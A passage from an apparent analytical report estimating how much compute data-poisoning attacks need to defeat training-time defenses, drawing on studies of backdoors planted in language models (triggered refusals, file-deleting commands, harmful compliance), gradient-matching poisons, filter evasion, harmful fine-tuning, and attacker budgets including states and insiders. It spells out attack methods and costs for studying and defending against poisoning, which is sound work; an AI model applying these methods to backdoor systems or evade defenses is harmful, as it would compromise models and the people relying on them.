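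Cryptographers can also often prove that breaking a system would require solving a particular mathematical problem. They cannot prove that the problem is hard, but many people have tried to solve it, and everyone knows which assumption the system depends on. The estimated cost of an attack can still fall if someone finds a better algorithm.

Training-time defenses have no equivalent of key length, which lets a cryptographer make attacks much harder with little extra computation. If an attack needs $n$ victim-scale runs, doubling the compute per run doubles both the attacker's compute and the defender's. To raise the attacker's compute relative to their own, defenders would have to increase $n$, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. Nor has anyone shown that finding poisons against defenses such as EPIC or NONE would require solving a well-studied hard problem. Attack experiments can only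 put an upper bound on the compute needed to break a defense, because when one attack fails, another might still succeed with the same compute or less.

Certified defenses avoid the difficulty by assuming a limit on the number of poisons instead of on the attacker's compute. Suppose a defender uses partitioning with voting, and 70 of the 100 models label an image "cat" while 30 label it "dog". Each added poison reaches only one model, so 19 poisons can change at most 19 votes, no matter how much compute the attacker has. "Cat" would still win by at least 51 to 49.

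The defender can prove this by counting votes, without considering how an attacker might choose the poisons. A guarantee about compute would have to rule out every possible method of finding them, including ones nobody has thought of. For altered test inputs, Garg and colleagues show that if a classifier resists attackers with limited compute better than those with unlimited compute, and its inputs are easy to sample, then certain problems must be hard for every efficient algorithm. Proving that without any assumptions would settle whether P equals NP, which is still an open question.

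Certificates also have limits. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) point out that most certificates for poisoning assume an attacker who alters part of the dataset before training starts. They develop certificates for attackers who watch the training and respond to it. Carlini and colleagues note that proofs for adversarial examples generally cover only specific inputs, which makes them weaker than proofs in cryptography. The voting guarantee is also specific to each input. On another image, the vote might be 52 to 48, and two poisons could produce a tie.

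A guarantee against 19 poisons does not cover an attacker who can add 250. Beyond the certified number, the defender has to rely on experiments again, and their results may depend on how much compute the attacker has for choosing the poisons.

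## How many training runs an adaptive attack needs

An attacker who faces no defense may need no training runs. In a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, researchers used 250 documents to plant a backdoor that made a language model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. They wrote every document to a fixed recipe, which takes almost no computation. Anthropic puts the 250 documents at about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data for the largest model in the study.

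Finding out that 250 poisoned documents were enough took far more work. The researchers trained 72 models, using three random seeds for each of 24 combinations of model size, amount of clean data and number of poisoned documents. Planting 100 documents did not reliably create the backdoor, but planting 250 or 500 did. Later attackers can use this result without repeating the experiments, and anyone unsure of the number can plant extra documents instead of running trials.

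Anthropic does not know whether the pattern continues in larger models. It also may not hold for more harmful behavior, such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety training, which earlier researchers found harder to plant. The poisons also did not have to survive a targeted defense. Attacking an undefended model can therefore cost almost nothing, and a defense that stops fixed-recipe poisons raises the cost to that of the cheapest attack that still works.

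### How the price of optimized poisons fell

A fixed recipe is not enough for every goal. If the poisons have to be images with correct labels and barely visible changes, the attacker has to work out which changes will steer the victim's training. MetaPoison, the 2020 attack by Huang and colleagues, traces the effect of the poisons through two training steps on each of 24 networks, and repeats this 60 times. Working backwards through the steps doubles the computation. For each poison, that makes

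$$2 \times 2 \times 60 \times 24 = 5{,}760$$

forward and backward passes. (A forward pass runs an image through the network, and a backward pass works out how small changes would alter the result.) Despite the large count, making 500 poisons for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, took only about 6 GPU-hours, or $12 at $2 an hour.

The MetaPoison attack took little compute because any work on CIFAR-10 does. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) measured the attack's compute in epochs, or passes through the training data. Their total of about 8,900 epochs included the initial training of the 24 networks and the processing of clean images along with the poisons. The victim models in the MetaPoison experiments trained for 200 epochs, so the attack used about as much compute as training 44 victims.

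Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would take more than 500 GPU-days on ImageNet, which has over a million training images. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is over $24,000. Their own attack, gradient matching, took less than 4 GPU-hours, or $8, so the price had fallen by a factor of over 3,000 within a year.

Gradient matching needs much less compute than MetaPoison because it uses only one trained network, which stays fixed while the attacker adjusts the poisons. Each adjustment involves only the poisoned images, which might be 0.1% of the dataset, while MetaPoison repeatedly runs clean data through two dozen networks. Gradient matching also worked better against a standard network on CIFAR-10, succeeding 90% of the time compared with 43% for MetaPoison. On ImageNet, it succeeded 80% of the time against one type of network after changing 0.05% of the images.

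Some of that drop in compute depends on the setting. The figure of 500 GPU-days was calculated by counting passes, since running MetaPoison on ImageNet was impractical. The new attack started from a public pretrained network, so the attacker didn't have to train one, and the victim used no defense. If the victim trains with an unusual defense, there may be no public network trained the same way, and the attacker would have to train one. The attack would then require at least one victim-scale training run in addition to the few GPU-hours.

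Not every change to the victim's training has this effect. Many developers use data augmentation, which means randomly shifting, cropping and flipping images during training. Geiping and colleagues found that poisons optimized without augmentation succeeded every time against a victim that did not use it, but only 33% of the time against one that did. When they applied the same kind of random changes while optimizing the poisons, the success rate rose back to 91%. This required no extra training by the attacker, because augmentation is easy to imitate on a finished network.

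Not knowing the victim's architecture took more compute to overcome. In a benchmark with a tighter limit on visible changes, poisons made with a ResNet-18 network succeeded 45% of the time against ResNet-18 victims and 8% against victims with a different architecture, VGG11. Geiping and colleagues then made poisons with six networks, two for each of three architectures. Success against VGG11 rose to 35%, while success against ResNet-18 stayed about the same. If the attacker can use public networks, the extra five add little compute. If the attacker had to train all six with the victim's defense switched on, the attack would need six victim-scale training runs instead of one.

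### One retrained copy against a strong defense

In adversarial poisoning, a 2021 defense by Geiping and colleagues, the defender crafts fresh poisons during training. To adapt, the attacker has to train a stand-in for the defender's model in the same way. Even with this stand-in, gradient matching failed in all 20 trials.

The researchers tested the defense on seven combinations of attack and training setup, adapting the attacks where they could. Average success rates ranged from 56% to 100% without the defense, and from 0% to 10% when the defender trained against gradient matching. MetaPoison, for instance, fell from 70% to 10%. In some of these tests, the victim retrained only the last layer of a pretrained model, and the attacker had an exact copy of the defended model. In that setup, the defense reduced the success rate of attacks from 100% to 0%.

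Geiping and colleagues also tried adapting the attack by running the defense's own poison-crafting step while optimizing the attacker's poisons. This weakened the attack, because the extra step made it too hard to find useful changes to the images.

The results are good evidence that the defense works against an attacker who has enough compute for about one victim-scale run, although an attack with a true success rate of 14% would still fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. The results are not evidence about an attacker who has enough compute for hundreds of runs. That attacker could retrain many stand-in models so that the poisons are not fitted to the quirks of just one. The attacker could also train a fresh model on each candidate set of poisons, with the defense on, and release only a set that worked. The main experiments did not include such a search.

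An attacker may also find a weak spot without any runs. Geiping and colleagues separately tested a defense against backdoors whose trigger is a small patch on the image. The defender has to decide in advance which patches to train against. Training with random noise patches reduced the success of a noise-like trigger from 70% to 30%, but only reduced the success of a Firefox logo from 80% to 66%. Training with patches cut from other images reduced the success of both to 26%. Against the noise-patch defense, an attacker could have kept most of the backdoor's success by choosing a logo as the trigger.

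### When an idea replaces the training runs

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) got past four well-known defenses by working out why they succeed. In all four, the defender trains a model on the suspect data, then looks at how the model represents each example internally. Backdoor poisons usually form a separate cluster, which the defender removes before training again.

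An attacker could keep training, filtering and adjusting until some poisons survived. Qi and colleagues instead started from what they suspected was the cause of the clusters, which is that the model learns the trigger as a shortcut, a signal so strong that it outweighs everything else in the image. So they designed poisoned datasets in which the trigger alone does not determine the label. Some images carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, and the triggers vary and are weaker than the one the attacker uses later.

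SPECTRE, the strongest of the four filters, had cut the success rate of each of six earlier attacks to below 8%. After SPECTRE had cleaned the data, one of the new attacks still succeeded 69% of the time and the other 95%. SPECTRE found 7% of the mislabeled poisons from the first attack and none from the second. These are averages over three runs on CIFAR-10, with 150 mislabeled poisons per run.

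Making the poisons takes no victim-scale runs because they follow a fixed rule, but developing that rule did take some. Qi and colleagues varied how many correctly labeled trigger images they added to one of the attacks, and the number mattered a lot. With none, SPECTRE found 67% of the poisons and the attack succeeded only 9% of the time. These were short runs on a small network, and the code is now public, so the next attacker does not have to repeat them.

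The weaker of the two new attacks succeeded 77% of the time with no defense, compared with 89% for the ordinary attack it was based on. Both new attacks become easier to detect as the number of poisons grows, and at 1,000 poisons they had lost much of their stealth. The trick works because the four filters share one assumption. EPIC, NONE and adversarial poisoning rely on other assumptions, and an attacker may or may not find a comparable trick against them.

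### What a few hundred trials can buy

For attackers who have no such idea, the best measurements of how much trial runs help come from Muhamed and colleagues (September 2026). They attacked LLaMA-3-8B with three backdoors: one made the model refuse ordinary requests, one made it answer with a command that deletes files, and one made it agree to harmful requests.

They used two sizes of trial. A small trial fine-tuned the model on 100 to 200 clean examples plus a few poisons, which took about 3 minutes on one GPU. A full trial used about 900 to 1,000 clean examples and twice as many passes through the data, which took about 40 minutes. For each backdoor, they ran about 1,500 small trials to train the predictor described earlier, a small language model that takes the text of the poisons as input. They then ran full trials on about 10 of the poison sets it ranked highest and chose the best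 one.

The small trials account for nearly all of the 76 GPU-hours mentioned earlier, which Muhamed and colleagues price at $75 to $150. To compare this with other attacks, it helps to convert everything to full trials. If an attacker runs $m$ small trials, each costing a fraction $r$ of a full one, and then $a$ full trials, the total is

$$n = mr + a.$$

Here $r = 3/40$, so the attack used as much compute as $n = 1{,}500 \times 3/40 + 10 = 122.5$ full trials. Running all 1,500 trials at full size would have taken 1,000 GPU-hours, or $2,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

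The paper includes a fair comparison, in which the attacker spends about the same compute on full trials of random sets and keeps the best one:

| How the attacker chooses the poisons | Cost in full trials | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random set, untested | 0 | 20% | 29% | 34% | 28% |
| Best of 10 random sets | 10 | 29% | 35% | 37% | 34% |
| Best of 120 random sets | 120 | 58% | 49% | 48% | 52% |
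| 1,500 small trials, then 10 full trials | about 122 | 80% | 69% | 58% | 69% |

An attacker who runs no trials succeeds 28% of the time on average. Ten trials raise that rate by only 6 points, but 120 nearly double it. Using most of that same compute on small trials adds another 17 points. The benefit varies by backdoor and is largest for refusals, where good sets are rare.

The compute needed to attack a larger victim depends heavily on $r$, so the size of the victim's run protects a defender less when small trials predict its results well. Suppose the victim's run takes 100 times as much compute. If the same small trials still predict its results, $r$ falls to 0.00075 and the attack takes as much compute as about 11 victim-scale runs. If only full-sized trials are informative, $r$ is 1 and the attack takes as much as 1,510 runs.

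Muhamed and colleagues have shown that small trials can predict the results of larger ones when the gap between them is modest. Trials of both sizes fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter model and differed only in the amount of data, the number of poisons and the length of training. The researchers expect attacks on models with 70 billion parameters or more to need better predictors or trials that use less compute. They did not test pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model.

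More trials also bring smaller and smaller gains. Because a trial takes only about a minute on SmolLM, a model with 360 million parameters, Muhamed and colleagues could try a much wider range of budgets on it. A method that estimates each poison's influence separately reached a 36% success rate with 10 trials. Their own method reached 68% with about 370. Reinforcement learning, in which a second language model learned from the trial results how to write poisons, reached 74% but needed about 6,500 trials. Random search leveled off at about 45%.

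In that experiment, an attacker would have lost 6 percentage points if their budget had been cut from 6,500 trials to 370, and another 32 if it had been cut from 370 to 10. If defended models behave similarly, a defense that limits attackers to hundreds of runs instead of thousands would help little. It would have to limit them to a few dozen runs or fewer to make a real difference.

### When the attacker's trials do not match the victim's training

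All of this assumes that the attacker can imitate the victim's training fairly well. Muhamed and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker gets the model wrong. They tried sets chosen for LLaMA-3-8B on nine other models without a new search. The best of 10 chosen sets beat the best of 10 random ones on six of the nine models for the refusal and compliance backdoors, but on only four for the command backdoor. So an attacker who has to guess the victim's model can expect some benefit from the search, but cannot count on it.

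Attackers do not need to own the victim's model or see its weights. Muhamed and colleagues also attacked Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, through a commercial service that fine-tunes it for customers. After 200 trials, their attack succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 46% for the best of 200 random sets. Each trial took about 10 minutes of GPU time, or about 33 GPU-hours in total.

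Randomness is a more serious complication. In the main experiments, the researchers removed it by training on all the data at once, so that the same poisons always gave the same result. When they repeated the test with the small random batches used in ordinary training, their chosen sets still did better on average than those chosen by influence estimates, but results varied from seed to seed.

Another test doubled the clean data and kept the poisons fixed. The attack failed completely under the repeatable training method, but under ordinary training it succeeded up to 71% of the time with some seeds. An attacker who ran one trial could easily have overestimated or underestimated the attack. Running every trial with three seeds would be more reliable, but would raise the compute needed from about 122 full trials to about 367.

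Training runs also take less time than their number suggests, because most can run at the same time. Muhamed and colleagues put the small-scale search at about five and a half hours on 16 GPUs. Needing 1,500 trials would hardly delay an attacker who could rent 16 GPUs.

The search method cost much more to develop than to use. The reported experiments took 5,000 to 8,000 GPU-hours, and exploratory work roughly doubled that. At $2 an hour, the whole project would have cost about $20,000 to $32,000, more than 100 times as much as one small-scale search. The researchers released their code but not finished poison sets, so later attackers have to pay for the search but not for developing the method, just as they don't have to pay again for the 72 models behind the 250-document result.

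### What a defense could change

Muhamed and colleagues did not test their poisons against any defense designed to stop them. They used 122 full trials to strengthen an attack that already worked, so making a blocked attack work could take a very different number.

Each trial would have to include the defense, which usually slows training and so predictably increases the compute per trial. The effect on the number of trials is much harder to predict, because it depends on whether the attacker can still learn from failed trials. Even without a defense, 82% of random sets for the refusal backdoor had a success rate of zero in the small trials. If the attacker had looked only at success rates, most trials would have been wasted. The researchers avoided this by measuring the loss on prompts with the trigger, which showed that some failed sets had come closer to working than others.

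A defense might leave that signal intact. The attacker could then run the same search with the defense switched on and might need a similar number of trials. But if the defense makes nearly every set fail equally badly, the predictor has nothing to learn from, and the attacker is left guessing. When a fraction $q$ of all sets gets through, the number of random trials needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is about

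$$n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{q} \approx \frac{3}{q}.$$

If a fraction $q$ of poison sets survives the defense, an attacker who picks sets at random needs about $3/q$ trials for a 95% chance of finding one that survives. That is about 3,000 trials if one set in 1,000 survives, and about 30 if one in 10 does. A defender could estimate $q$ for a small model by training on random sets, but the estimate only covers the poisons the defender thought to include. A pool of ordinary backdoor poisons would not have included Qi and colleagues' attacks, which worked against SPECTRE on the first attempt once the design was right.

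The loss is worth measuring too. If no random set succeeds but the loss still varies a lot from set to set, a search like the one above may be able to use that variation to find a set that does succeed, so a success rate of zero is less reassuring than it looks. Running 1,500 small trials with a defense switched on would cost about $75 to $150 multiplied by the defense's slowdown. Most research groups could afford this, and it would give a first real estimate of how many more trials an attacker needs because of the defense.

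### How a similar cost barrier held up

Researchers who design defenses to make harmful fine-tuning take too much training have usually tested them against a fine-tuning run of fixed length. Zloczower and colleagues tested such defenses with 72 attacks that were deliberately simple in everything but length, and all 72 left the model more harmful than at release. Every attack used the same 9,000 harmful examples and the same training objective, and ran for three passes through the data, or 3,375 training steps. The attacker did not adapt any of them to the particular defense.

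On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the defended models' scores rose by an average of 0.37. Most of the models became more harmful during the first pass, over about the same stretch of training as the undefended models, so in those cases the defense did not delay the attack much. A version of Llama-2 defended with Vaccine went from 0.01 to 0.39 at the highest learning rate, while its score on tests of general ability rose from 45% to 54%.

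The exception mentioned earlier was VAA, a defense that kept the harmfulness of the Zephyr model below 0.07. But VAA lowered the model's score on ability tests from 66% to 43%, even before the attack. With the same defense on Qwen3, harmfulness rose to 0.36 at the highest learning rate, though the attack also badly damaged the model's abilities.

Zloczower and colleagues trace these failures to how designers represent the attacker. They found that each of the 15 defenses they surveyed protects against something limited, such as small changes to the model's weights or a short simulated attack. Nothing maintains the protection once the attacker trains past that limit. Their own attacks each used one random seed and the same dataset, and ran for at most three passes, so even VAA on Zephyr might fail with more training.

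The evidence on adversarial poisoning has a similar gap, since the main tests gave the attacker about one retrained stand-in model. Still, increasing the budget is much harder for a poisoner than for someone who has the model's weights. Someone with the weights can keep training the same copy and check it at any time, and the attacks by Zloczower and colleagues each took one fairly short fine-tuning run. A poisoner has to train another model to find out whether a new set of poisons survives the defense.

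## What state and insider attackers can afford

If every test of a set of poisons takes a training run, and runs are expensive enough, that leaves only attackers who can buy a great many runs. States are the obvious candidates. Insiders work for the victim, so they may not have to buy any.

Schneider (2007), in a draft computer security textbook, ranks attackers in ten steps, following the work of a US Defense Science Board task force. The list starts with people who cause trouble by accident and rises through thrill-seeking hackers, angry employees and criminals to states that want to overthrow a government. The list doesn't include budgets, and Schneider warns that motivation can make up for a lack of money.

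RAND (2024), a US research organization, developed a scale with budgets for a report on protecting AI models from theft. Its five classes describe what a single operation can draw on. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, apply the same scale to the theft of training methods:

| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget for one operation |
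|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Individual professional hackers | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, for their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

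RAND left data poisoning out of its analysis because poisoning is less likely to help anyone steal a model. Its budgets therefore show roughly what each kind of attacker spends on one operation, not what anyone has spent on poisoning.

### Criminals can already pay for fine-tuning runs

Even a class 1 attacker could pay for the $150 search that Muhamed and colleagues ran, and a lone professional could easily afford $2,000 for 1,500 full trials.

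A criminal group with $1 million could run about 750,000 full trials at $1.33 each. A defense would have to make the attack take 500 times as much compute as 1,500 full trials to price that group out, and 5,000 times as much to price out a class 4 state operation. The objection that states can pay is correct for fine-tuning at this scale, but most other attackers can pay too.

### What a frontier training run costs in 2026

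Pretraining costs far more, though companies rarely publish the price. RAND cites figures of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that xAI spent about $490 million to train Grok 4, using 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's estimates up to July 2026. The most expensive run in that data cost about ten times as much as GPT-4's.

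Not every leading model takes that much compute to train. In December 2026, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) to train. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), these include models that set new performance records. A reply to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest Claude models may still have used more.

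Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula for turning FLOP into dollars:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

For pretraining, Denain and Wu assume a chip that peaks at $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second, a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, and utilization (the share of peak speed that training achieves in practice) of 15% to 35%. Under these assumptions, $10^{26}$ FLOP takes 80 million to 187 million GPU-hours and costs $120 million to $560 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so a model that relied on it heavily would cost more, while newer chips would probably lower the cost.

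These figures affect Rosati's argument that a defense could stop everyone who cannot train a model from scratch. Rosati imagined leading models that cost billions of dollars, and Epoch AI once projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Some may, but more attackers could afford to train a model that costs $200 million, so the defense would stop fewer of them.

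The price of a given level of performance also falls quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, matching a $100 million model two years later would cost about $12.5 million. Developers tend to spend the savings on better models, but if a developer keeps performance fixed instead, the attacker's trial runs get cheaper too.

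### When a state can pay for pretraining runs

Take an invented victim whose training run costs $100 million. Suppose the attacker needs as many trials as Muhamed and colleagues used, about 1,500 small ones and 10 at full size. The price then depends mostly on how small the 1,500 trials can be. The number of chips in this table assumes $2 per GPU-hour:

| The attacker's trials | Cost | Chips needed for a year |
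|---|---|---|
| 1,500 full runs | $150 billion | 8.6 million |
| 10 full runs and 1,500 proxy runs at 7.5% of the price | $12.25 billion | 700,000 |
| 10 full runs and 1,500 proxy runs at 1% of the price | $2.5 billion | 143,000 |
| 1,500 proxy runs at 0.1% of the price, with no full runs | $150 million | 8,600 |

It is hard to imagine any state paying $150 billion for the most expensive version. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so $150 billion would cover almost four years of spending at that rate. The cheapest version is well within a class 5 budget but costs 15 times a class 4 budget.

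The second row uses the ratio between small and full trials in the fine-tuning experiments, and it costs 12 times a class 5 budget. So a state would need much smaller proxies than those. Let $B$ be the attacker's budget and $R$ the price of a victim-scale run. An attacker who wants $m$ proxy runs and $a$ full runs can afford proxies that cost at most a fraction

$$r \le \frac{B/R - a}{m}$$

of a full run. With $1 billion, 1,500 proxies and one full run as a final check, the limit is 0.6%. A class 4 operation cannot afford even one full run. If it spends its whole $10 million on 1,500 proxies, each can cost about $6,700, or 0.007% of the victim's run. Whether trials that small can predict the result of pretraining is an open question.

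A state could also spend $1 billion on ten full runs instead of using proxies. But in the fine-tuning experiments, ten random trials added little, even without a defense.

A government that cared enough could exceed RAND's budgets, and national cyber budgets give some idea of how far. According to RAND, the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, so the $2.5 billion attack would have taken about two-thirds of that. North Korea's yearly cyber spending is estimated at $400 million to $800 million, so the $150 million attack would take 19% to 38% of it.

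RAND also warns that the full price of an attack can overstate what a state pays, because states reuse their tools and infrastructure. The same could be true of computers. By Epoch's figures, training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, for a total of $25 million to $62 million, or 5% to 13% of the estimated cost of the run. A state that already owned enough idle chips might pay little more than the cost of electricity for each run. But it would need many chips, and idle AI chips are valuable to anyone who wants to train models or sell computing time.

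Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which leaves many chips outside the leading labs. A large state should easily find 8,600 chips for a year, but finding 700,000 would mean diverting a huge national resource to one attack.

A higher price may reduce how often states attack, even when they can pay it. The most capable states can each run more than 100 class 4 operations a year, but they reserve class 5 operations for their few highest priorities. If a defense raises the price from $5 million to $150 million, poisoning one company's model has to compete with an intelligence service's most important operations.

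### How insiders lower the price

RAND puts insiders in class 3 with criminal gangs because robust protection against either takes a similar investment. An insider usually has much less money and expertise than a gang, but much better access.

An insider's access can replace training runs, because an engineer on the training team could look up the victim's architecture, data and defense, which outsiders have to guess. A wrong guess can badly weaken an attack, as it did when gradient matching did not account for the victim's data augmentation.

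The engineer might also be able to see the secrets that some defenses depend on, such as the random seed for module switching or SAGE's private list of checked examples. A developer can protect a seed by having a program draw it after the data is final. A list of checked examples is harder to protect, because people have to check the examples and may remember them.

The lab has also paid for research that would help an attacker. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with about $500 million going to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to work such as scaling experiments, synthetic data and basic research. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs took 23% and 12% of the R&D compute budget.

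An insider could learn from records of the scaling experiments how well small runs predict large ones under the lab's training recipe, which would help the insider choose a proxy. The records would not show how a particular set of poisons behaves. To learn that, the insider would have to slip the poisons into the data for routine experiments or start separate trials on the employer's machines, and the employer would pay for the trials in either case.

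An insider could use only so much compute without anyone noticing. A 76 GPU-hour fine-tuning search would be easy to pass off as ordinary work. The $150 million search equals only about a day and a half of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, but it takes 75 million GPU-hours, almost a third of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. An employee could hardly hide that, so an insider attacking a pretraining run would probably have to use far fewer trials or rely on knowledge alone.

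Some insiders don't need to poison the data. Someone who can edit the training code can switch the defense off, and someone who can replace the finished weights can substitute a backdoored version. Both can get past a training-time defense without spending compute to break it, and only other controls, such as code review and restricted access, can stop them. Those controls may push an insider back toward poisoning, since one odd document among millions is easier to explain than a code change with the insider's name on it.

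Other insiders have hardly any advantage. A contractor who labels data can add poisons but may know nothing about the defense and have no way to run experiments, and would then face almost the same costs as an outsider. Developers therefore have to estimate separately for each job how much a defense raises an insider's costs.

Outsiders can also learn what insiders know. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about human sources, including employees who give away details in casual conversation or conference talks. The researchers point out that a stolen training recipe is of little use without the compute, data and talent to train with it. A poisoner needs less of these, because the recipe only has to make small proxy runs more accurate. Keeping the recipe secret may therefore matter more for preventing poisoning than its usefulness to rival developers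 would suggest.

### Attackers can take a cheaper route

An attacker who can reach the same goal in several ways will normally choose the cheapest. If the routes cost $c_1, c_2, \ldots, c_k$, the attacker's cost is

$$c = \min(c_1, c_2, \ldots, c_k),$$

so making poisoning more expensive helps only until it costs as much as the next cheapest route.

Suppose, with invented figures, that poisoning a model costs $150, stealing an engineer's login and switching off the defense costs $40,000, and bribing the engineer to switch it off costs $500,000. A defense that raises the cost of poisoning to $15,000 makes the model 100 times as expensive to attack. A defense that raises the cost of poisoning to $15 million is 1,000 times as expensive to break as the first, but it raises the attacker's cost only from $15,000 to $40,000, because the attacker would steal the login instead.

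Large organizations have many such openings. RAND lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights and concludes that strong protection against one category of attack does not protect against the others. One example is a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. The experts in the 2026 study judged several routes feasible even for class 1 attackers, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and tampering with open-source software. Both studies are about theft, but a stolen password or a corrupted software library could also let someone change a training run.

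Another kind of poisoning may be cheaper than breaking the defense. If a developer defends pretraining but fine-tunes the model on unchecked public data, the attacker can poison the fine-tuning data instead. An attacker who wants any chatbot to recommend a fraudulent product may do just as well by poisoning another developer's undefended model.

The routes differ in their risk of detection, though. Anyone can publish a web page under a false name, while a bribe requires contact with someone who might report it, and a break-in can leave evidence. A hobbyist who can no longer afford to poison a model may give up. A state already employs people who break into networks, recruit informants and tamper with equipment, so one more such operation costs it relatively little. The attackers who could pay for hundreds of training runs are therefore the most likely to have a cheaper option.

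This can reverse once a lab has protected its code, networks and staff, because poisoning public data may then become the cheapest way to attack it, and the cost of poisoning becomes the attacker's cost. Attackers can also use poisoning to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe attackers who poison training data so that the deployed model collects or sends out a lab's secrets when triggered, and they report that security staff at frontier AI companies see this as a growing concern.

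### How much loss the remaining attackers could cause

A defense that stops most attackers may still leave most of the danger. Consider a developer who expects the following attempts each year, again with invented figures:

| Attackers | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 20 | 50% | $1 million | $10 million |
| Criminal groups | 2 | 50% | $10 million | $10 million |
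| States | 0.2 | 50% | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Total | 22.2 | | | $120 million |

The figure of 0.2 means one state attempt every five years. A defense that stops all the hobbyists and criminals, but no states, removes 99% of the attempts but only 17% of the expected loss. A developer who judged the defense by the number of attempts it stopped would greatly overrate it.

The 17% depends heavily on the figures for states. If states made one attempt every 25 years, their share of the expected loss would fall to $20 million and the same defense would remove half of the total. If they attacked every five years but each success cost $100 million, the defense would remove two-thirds. Developers have little evidence for choosing among these scenarios. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the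 number of public cases is a poor guide to how often states try.

If the higher price also led states to make half as many attempts, the expected loss would fall by another $50 million, more than twice what the developer saves by stopping all the hobbyists and criminals. The $50 million saving would shrink if states turned to break-ins instead. The saving from stopping criminals would also shrink if they changed methods. If half of their attempts moved to stolen logins and succeeded just as often, the defense would save $15 million a year instead of $20 million.

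Weaker attackers, such as hobbyists and criminals, could also return if a state's poisons or methods became public. Schneider notes that almost anyone can launch an expensive attack once someone has packaged it.

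## Whether the attacker gets one attempt or many

An attacker with enough money can buy any number of practice runs, but not extra chances to poison a particular model. The defender decides when to collect data and when to train, and the attacker has to fit around that schedule. Most poisoning attacks go through the same steps:

1. The attacker prepares the poisons and releases them, for instance by publishing web pages.
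2. The defender, or whoever maintains the dataset that the defender uses, collects the data.
3. The defender chooses a training method, including any defense.
4. The defender trains the model.
5. The defender deploys the model, and the attacker can try to exploit it.

A one-shot attacker must release the poisons before the victim trains and cannot revise them afterwards. The defender can choose a defense later, possibly years after the release. A defender who announces a defense in advance and sticks to it loses this advantage, because the attacker can test poisons against it before releasing any.

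### Poisons that have to beat every later model

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, study a case where the order of moves strongly favors the defender. The attacker here is a person protecting their privacy, and the defender is a company that scrapes photos to train a facial recognition system. Tools such as Fawkes and LowKey make barely visible changes to a user's photos before the user posts them. A model trained on the altered photos should learn misleading features and then fail to recognize that person in an unaltered photo taken by a security camera or a stalker.

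The paper describes two games. In the static game, the attacker alters a set of labeled photos and the defender trains one model on them. The attacker wins if the changes are small and the model misidentifies an unaltered photo. Ordinary tests of poisoning attacks measure roughly the same thing.

The dynamic game has many rounds. In each round, the attacker releases new altered photos and the defender adds them to everything collected so far. Both sides can change their methods between rounds, but the attacker can't change photos that the defender already has. Suppose that in round 10 the defender finds a training method that resists every attack used up to round 6. The defender can then train on only the photos from those six rounds. Old photos are good enough because faces change slowly, and a model trained on photos of a person at age 20 can still recognize them at 30.

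The poisoned photos from round 1 have to work against every training method that anyone uses later. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can be no arms race between poisons and defenses, because the defender can always apply a new defense to old poisons.

### How Fawkes and LowKey fared

They tested this with over 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 repetitions, they treated one celebrity as the user and altered all of that person's training photos. WebFace, an existing facial recognition model, misidentified the tools' users 55% to 77% of the time, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for people who used no protection.

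A company can adapt to the tools. Both are public, so the researchers ran them on photos of other celebrities and trained the model to treat altered and unaltered photos of the same person alike. The error rate for the tools' users then fell to the level for everyone else. *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, an ICLR Blogposts commentary on the paper, puts that level at 5% to 8%. The researchers also trained a detector on photos of 25 people, and it caught 99.8% of the altered photos of 20 others.

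A company can also wait for better models, without knowing anything about the tools. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and failed against MagFace, a model released in March 2021. LowKey still worked against MagFace. But when the researchers fine-tuned CLIP, an OpenAI image model, on faces, LowKey raised the model's error rate only from about 8% on ordinary photos to 16%.

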